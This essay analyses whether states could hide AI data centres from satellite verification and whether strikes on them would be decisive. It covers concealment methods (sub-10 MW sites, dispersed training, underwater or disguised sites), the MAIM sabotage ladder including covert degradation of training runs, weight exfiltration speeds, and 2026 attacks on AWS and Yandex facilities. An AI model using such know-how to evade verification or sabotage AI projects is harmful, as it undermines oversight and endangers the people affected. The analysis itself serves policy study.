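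Identifying who uses a site is harder. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a 221 MW data centre in Inner Mongolia whose chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance. AI companies often rent computing power under secret agreements, so even a correct list of owners would not show which projects ran where. There are also many candidate sites. According to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, the development zone around Huawei's campus has 62 computing centres. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 campuses above 100 MW announced worldwide since 2021.

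Finding the largest sites therefore takes very little AI. A search for mobile launchers needs a new image every few minutes, but a data centre that takes two years to build can be photographed 24 times at one image a month. Analysts also have time to rule out false alarms, because a suspicious building will still be there after a week of study. Epoch uses AI tools to look for permits and addresses, which saves time but isn't essential. AI could help more with smaller sites, since the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images better for following construction than for finding data centres from scratch.

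### How large a secret site could be

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Below that, a data centre is hard to distinguish from an ordinary building. The limit applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide, so a disguised data centre could be larger and still be missed.

Training xAI's Grok 4, an advanced model, used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips, which would draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, according to the same paper, so a state might be able to power such a site without using the public grid. Sensors that detect underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data centre from other tunnels.

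In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. The heat from buried computers still has to reach the air, a river or the sea. This is a strong objection to hiding a 1,000 MW site, but a weaker one for a 130 MW site, whose heat a state could try to pass off as a factory's.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and thermal sensors would probably miss the site except in shallow, calm water. Maintenance would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000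 would be interrupted about every half hour, and the capsules would have to be raised before anyone could open them for repairs. Building the site would also require specialized cable-laying ships, whose movements others can track. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely hide its computers underground or disguise the site as an industrial plant.

The supply of chips also limits a secret project. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch could not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China in general. The rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. That is enough for a cluster the size of Grok 4's, but it doesn't show that anyone has gathered them in one place. Smuggling could add to the supply, and so could renting chips abroad,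 for instance in Malaysia, although renting hides only who is using the chips and not the building they are in. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* suggests that these two routes might drastically increase China's computing power.

### Dispersed training and better algorithms

A state could also divide a cluster among sites too small for satellites to detect reliably. It would need 13 sites of 10 MW each for the 130 MW cluster and about 95 to match Colossus 2. If each of the 13 sites independently had a 90 percent chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 25 percent. Finding one site would show that a secret project existed and give investigators a supplier or an employee to follow, though it would not reveal where the other sites were.

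The sites would also have to work together. In one common method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what their copies have learned. Slow links leave chips idle, and each added link is another that can fail. Epoch's guide forecast that most training would stay in single data centres for the following two years, because these were growing fast enough to hold the largest runs. That forecast is about what is convenient for companies, but a government that feared sabotage might accept slower training in return for safety.

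China may have some of the network it would need to train a leading model across many data centres. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor blog post, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and reportedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data centre. That figure is unverified, and it doesn't show that anyone has trained a leading model this way.

Better algorithms help a secret project more directly, by reducing the computing power it needs. Koopmanschap and Barten examined three tasks in enforcing an AI agreement: supervising declared sites, tracking new chips and detecting hidden sites. They expect detection to fail first as training requires less computing power. For example, if algorithmic progress cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 100 MW to train today would need about 11 MW in two years and less than 4 MW in three.

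But a state seeking dominance has to get ahead of its rivals, and they would benefit from most of the same progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued for two years, the largest site would grow about fivefold while a hidden one stayed below 10 MW. A small secret project could therefore reproduce older results much more easily than it could take the lead. To take the lead, it would need an algorithm that its better-equipped rivals did not have, which satellites could not detect.

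### Seeing how close a rival is

This limit matters most for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed as a regime in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. To act in time, a state has to know when its rival is approaching the threshold. Jason Ross Arnold gave four reasons to doubt that it could in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025):

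1. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals.
2. A breakthrough could come too quickly for intelligence services to recognize it and respond.
3. Many companies, each with several sites, would be working on the problem at once.
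4. Spying on a rival's progress looks much like stealing its technology and could itself worsen the conflict.

False alarms and missed breakthroughs would both be dangerous. In Arnold's example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistakes this for a bid for dominance and sabotages the project. The United States could also miss a new model design and find out only after China had won. *Refining MAIM*, a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the regime's red lines "unclear and unmonitorable".

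Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a government decide when to act. More usefully, they propose setting the red line early, when AI systems begin to conduct AI research without human involvement. They write that most projections put months to years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

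The time a rival has to respond depends on how quickly it can confirm that a company has automated its AI research. If the process took a year and confirmation took three months, the rival would have nine months left. If the process took only two months, confirmation would come too late. Satellites would be little help because automated research would run in the same buildings and on the same chips as ordinary work. An insider might notice much sooner that the company's researchers no longer designed the experiments.

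Espionage is therefore the most promising response, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". But Arnold thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States. American companies have been easy to penetrate, whereas Chinese ones have close ties to a state with few limits on counterintelligence. Some leading Chinese companies publish their models, which partly offsets the American disadvantage, but a company can publish one model and keep a better one secret. So the United States could know where China's data centres are and still know less about Chinese progress than China knows about American progress.

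Inspections could narrow the gap. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. These need the rival's consent and would cover only the sites it declared or the inspectors found. AI could also help analyse intelligence. Allison and Herzog report in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) that agencies already use pattern-recognition software on trade, financial and shipping records to find illicit nuclear purchases. The same method could trace chips, but it can't find a test result that never left the company's network. Arnold also expects states to spread false information that understates their progress, which could mislead the analysis.

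### Data centres as silos and weights as missiles

A large data centre, like a missile silo, is fixed and takes long enough to build that a rival can find it before it is ready. But a silo has only one purpose, so an attacker knows what it is for even though it may not know whether there is a missile inside. A data centre can hold thousands of working chips and still have nothing to do with a bid for dominance.

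Weights are more like a mobile missile, because their owner can move them if their location becomes unsafe. The speed of the transfer depends on the connection. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that sending the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits per second would take more than three years. At 10 gigabits per second, it would take less than a minute. The weights take up about 70 gigabytes, so they also fit on a memory stick.

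Unlike a missile, however, a model's weights can be in hundreds of places at once. As with launchers, a searcher likely to find any one copy could still miss one of many, and the owner could make more at almost no cost. But weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable computers, whereas a mobile missile can be fired from a forest road. Using a leading model on a large scale, or training its successor, takes a great many chips, which have to be housed in buildings that a rival can find.

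A nuclear weapons programme is in some ways a closer comparison to an AI project than a finished arsenal is. Allison and Herzog explain that producing the material for a bomb usually requires large plants or releases detectable emissions, while the weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material. Looking for AI projects by their computing power follows the same logic and could similarly miss hidden ones, as inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme until 1991. Computing power is also less informative than nuclear material. Few civilian activities need highly enriched uranium, but every large AI company needs data centres, so finding them all would only narrow down who might be close to a breakthrough.

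## Whether destroying an AI project would be decisive

A strike on an AI project is decisive if the rival cannot recover before the attacker gains a lasting advantage. Even heavy damage is not decisive if the attacker's own project advances too slowly while the rival rebuilds.

### Delay, parity and lasting defeat

The least a successful strike does is delay the rival. If the rival was ahead, a long enough delay brings the two projects level, which is parity. Lasting defeat requires the attacker to pull ahead and then turn its lead into a position that the rival can't reverse. If the attacker's own work continues undisturbed:

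attacker's lead after the strike = time the rival loses − rival's lead beforehand

If the rival is four months ahead, a strike that delays it by two months leaves it ahead, a four-month delay makes the two even, and a one-year delay puts the attacker eight months ahead.

An eight-month lead may not be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead so large that its holder could take over the world. The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans in every field. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large lead in AI would need two to five years to break out of MAD, so a rival that lost one year could be back in the race before then.

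A short lead would be worth much more if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and calculate that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into a year. At that pace, an eight-month lead would equal almost seven years of progress at the earlier speed. Satellites and interceptors would still take time to build and test, so the attacker's military advantage would grow more slowly than its software improved. But a strike just before a recursion began could be decisive, even if the same strike two years earlier would have achieved little.

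### Mutual assured AI malfunction

MAIM, the best-known proposal for threatening AI projects, does not require stopping a project permanently. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger every country, or keep control and dominate the others. States would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a government that expected sabotage would not make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues expected a stalemate that would postpone superintelligence. Delaying a project is enough to achieve this if states can delay it again whenever it recovers.

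They described a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. **Espionage** against developers' communications, devices and buildings.
2. **Covert sabotage**, such as secretly degrading a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Their precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant.
3. **Overt cyberattacks** on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
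4. **Physical attacks** on the same targets.
5. **Broader hostilities**, including attacks on many data centres or threats to things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical attacks would probably be unnecessary because milder steps would work. They also doubted that a state could protect its AI project by building underground. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still damage the project. They recommended that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

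Such an agreement would be harder to reach now that countries have other reasons to fortify their data centres. After Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in 2026, Emirati officials hinted at building underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. If a great power buried its computers to protect them from drones, rivals studying satellite images would struggle to tell whether it was preparing a bid for dominance.

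MAIM is also less like MAD than its name suggests. Under MAD, a state carries out its threat only after an enemy attacks it, whereas under MAIM it would have to strike first because of what a rival might soon build. Arnold and MIRI doubted that governments could tell when a rival was that close. Drawing the line early, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, would lead governments to sabotage some projects that would never have become dangerous.

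Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to AGI, since a country that expects the winner to dominate it has a reason to attack before the race is over. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this danger and propose that states contain it by making the escalation ladder clear in advance, placing large data centres far from cities, and inspecting one another's sites to avoid attacking ordinary commercial services by mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer cooperation but allow that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" might help. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how well governments could control a policy of sabotage such as MAIM.

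Secrecy helps a saboteur delay an AI project, but sabotage can't deter a government that doesn't know about it. Training results are hard to predict even without interference, so a developer may mistake sabotage for bad luck. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge. Revealing an intrusion would be the most convincing proof of that readiness, but the victim could then fix the vulnerability that allowed it.

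### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Until 2026 there was little evidence of how data centres would fare in a war. On March 1 that year, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby drone strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters called the UAE strike the first known time that military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight fires caused further damage. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported outages in banking and payments.

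At the end of April, 37 AWS services in the UAE were still disrupted and the company expected repairs to take several more months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres that are meant to keep working if another zone fails. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that in September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or in one of its three UAE zones.

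Customers were affected much less than the buildings were. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move after the first zone was damaged, and that most did so before the second one failed. The Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost prepared before any damage occurred, reserving computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. When a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data centre on September 23, only about one customer in 20 was affected, Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Scientific American.

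Ukraine's attacks on the Russian technology company Yandex in October came closer to a strike on an AI project. Within four days, drones hit three of Yandex's five data centres in Russia. Two of those hit housed all three of its supercomputers, which it used mainly to train neural networks, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

Accounts of the damage conflict. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought that smoke and soot had probably harmed the supercomputers, that cleaning them could take months, and that replacing their Nvidia chips could take years. The newspaper Kommersant's sources expected replacing the destroyed equipment to take up to six months, according to Meduza's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drone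 strikes* (2026). On October 26, Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were unharmed. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that the company had moved them to safer places and planned to use them for training again. Yandex has an interest in playing down its losses, while the specialists were inferring the damage from the fires and the design of the cooling system.

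If Yandex is telling the truth, its computers survived the loss of their buildings. Chips can be moved out of a data centre, but this would be much harder for a leading AI project. Judging by their rated speed, Yandex's three supercomputers contain only a few thousand chips, while Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 more powerful ones. A project that moved that many chips would still need another site with enough electricity and cooling to run them.

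Yandex's customers, like Amazon's, mainly lost data they had not copied. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* reports that by November the company had recovered 97.16 percent of the affected customer data and written off the rest. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data.

### Replacing computing power

The argument that a strike would be decisive first assumes that the victim's computing power is concentrated in a few places and slow to replace. Suppose a project has five equal sites that together would finish a training run in 100 days, and an attacker destroys four of them before the run begins. The remaining site would take about 500 days. The table shows how the delay changes under different assumptions.

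| Situation after the loss of four sites | Days to complete the run |
|---|---|
| One site does all the work from the beginning | 500 |
| A second site starts working after 180 days | 340 |
| Half of every site had been serving customers, and the remaining site stops serving them | 250 |
| The strike comes on day 60, and a copy of the partly trained model survives | 200 more |

The delay therefore ranges from about 150 to 400 days, even though the attacker destroys four-fifths of the project in every case. If the victim had been four months ahead, the attacker would end up between one and nine months ahead. The attacker couldn't easily predict the size of its lead, because that depends on how the victim was using its chips and where it kept its copies.

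The victim could also use computers from outside the project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a US congressional commission's proposal for a national AI project that would get chips through the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry. The United States could use the same law after an attack. If the project had held a tenth of the country's AI chips and the attack destroyed four-fifths of those, the country would lose only 8 percent of its total. To prevent recovery, the attacker would have to destroy much of the national supply, including chips at sites that mostly serve ordinary customers.

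Russia is in a much weaker position, because it has few large computing sites and sanctions make it hard to buy more chips. Even so, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*, which summarizes an analysis by Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, the effect of the Yandex attacks on Russian AI remains uncertain. China is in between. It has less computing power than the United States but makes some of its own chips, so it could replace losses without foreign permission, though perhaps slowly.

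### Copies of weights and the people who made them

An attacker can't count on destroying a model's weights, because the owner can keep copies offline or in several countries. In the illustration, the project could run its existing model from a saved copy at the remaining site, at about a fifth of its former capacity. It would lose the weights only if it had kept every copy at the destroyed sites. Keeping all the copies in one region would be risky, since AWS's separate zones in Bahrain failed within weeks of each other during the Gulf attacks.

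Covert sabotage is a greater danger to weights than bombing. If an intruder altered a model without being noticed, the owner might copy the damaged version into its backups. The owner could return to an older copy, but would first have to work out when the damage began and would lose all the training done since then.

Skilled staff would also survive most attacks on data centres, because they work elsewhere. They would know which methods had worked and which had failed, so a second attempt at the project would need less computing power than the first. A state that wanted to prevent this would have to target the researchers, a much graver act than destroying equipment.

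This protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the research. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory expect strategic advantage to depend less on scarce experts and more on abundant computing power. If most of a project's researchers were AI systems, losing four-fifths of its chips would also remove about four-fifths of its research workforce until the project found other computers to run those systems. The loss would then delay new ideas as well as training.

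### Whether followers could take over

Even if a project never recovered, others might soon reach the same level. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the leading ones. Generous and colleagues also judged in 2025 that open models were not far behind. If that gap held, a strike that delayed a leading company by a year would delay its country by only about four months, because other companies could start from a published model.

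The four-month figure is strong evidence against a permanent defeat at the present pace of progress. But it compares only models that people outside the companies can test, and a company might keep a much better one for its own research. A country that downloads an open model also gets the finished product without the chips it would need to train a successor. In an intelligence recursion, a four-month gap could be large, because at ten times the present pace it would equal more than three years of today's progress.

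The gap would also depend on which country was attacked. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open models, so destroying American sites would leave the supply of these models intact. An attack on China could interrupt it and might persuade the surviving companies to keep their work secret, though China would still have the models already public. The United States has several leading companies that could take over from one another, so an attacker would need to disable all of them to stop American progress, and each additional target would make the attack look more like the start of a general war.

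### The forces that remain

An attacker can tolerate a much less complete strike on data centres than on a nuclear arsenal. If a first strike destroyed four-fifths of Russia's 1,700 deployed strategic warheads, about 340 would remain, enough to devastate American cities. After a strike that destroyed four-fifths of an AI project, the remaining site could still be used to run old models and train new ones slowly, but not by itself to punish the attacker.

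Unlike a disarming first strike, a strike on data centres leaves the victim's nuclear and conventional forces intact. If the United States destroyed every large data centre in China, China could still launch its missiles, and the United States would have to rely on China choosing not to.

The victim could also respond in less extreme ways. Ukraine attacked Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Retaliation in kind could cancel the benefit of striking first. In the earlier example, a year's delay put the attacker eight months ahead. If the victim set the attacker back eight months, the two would be level, and a third country that had been four months behind the original leader would now be eight months ahead of both. An attack can be decisive only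 if the attacker can protect its own data centres as well as destroy its rival's.

Escalation is more likely if the same computers serve civilians and the armed forces. Iran claimed it struck the Bahrain site to learn how data centres supported enemy military and intelligence activities. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the US military used AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. If a great power used its data centres for nuclear command or early warning, it could mistake an attack on its AI project for the first stage of a disarming strike. Russia's published conditions for nuclear use could cover such an attack, even a conventional one.

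### Why a strike could still be tempting

Despite these dangers, an attack on a computing site may look much less suicidal than a nuclear first strike. It could use conventional weapons or malware and kill few people, and the attacker wouldn't have to find every target. A president who would never order an attack on hundreds of Chinese missile silos might consider one on a few buildings in Inner Mongolia. Building data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise, would save lives in an attack, but it would also remove one reason not to launch one.

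The wars of 2026 offer some support for this view. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, struck Russia's most powerful known supercomputer, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The United States did not use them either when Iran damaged Amazon's data centres. But these governments were already at war, the Amazon sites were outside the United States, and nobody thought Yandex was close to dominating the world with AI. An unprovoked attack on the leading American or Chinese project would be a far greater shock, especially if the victim believed it was about to lose its place as a great power.

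Cyberattacks may be the most tempting option because the victim might not know whom to blame. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution as one way powerful AI could make deterrence fail. A state that expected to escape blame would fear retaliation less. But the victim could also retaliate against the wrong country.

How much risk of war a government would accept also depends on what it thinks it is preventing. The earlier rule for nuclear crises calculates the highest acceptable risk by dividing the value of success by the harm of a nuclear war. Leaders who put these at 10 and 200 should accept no more than a 5 percent risk. But if they think a rival's superintelligence would be half as bad as nuclear war, they value stopping it at 100 and might accept a 50 percent risk.

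That calculation assumes that the strike stops the project for good. If it only delays the project for a year, the attacker gains a fraction of the value and may face the same decision again once the rival has recovered and better protected its computers. But leaders who expect a recursion within months may think a year is all they need. The governments most likely to strike are therefore those most confident, rightly or wrongly, that superintelligence will arrive soon.
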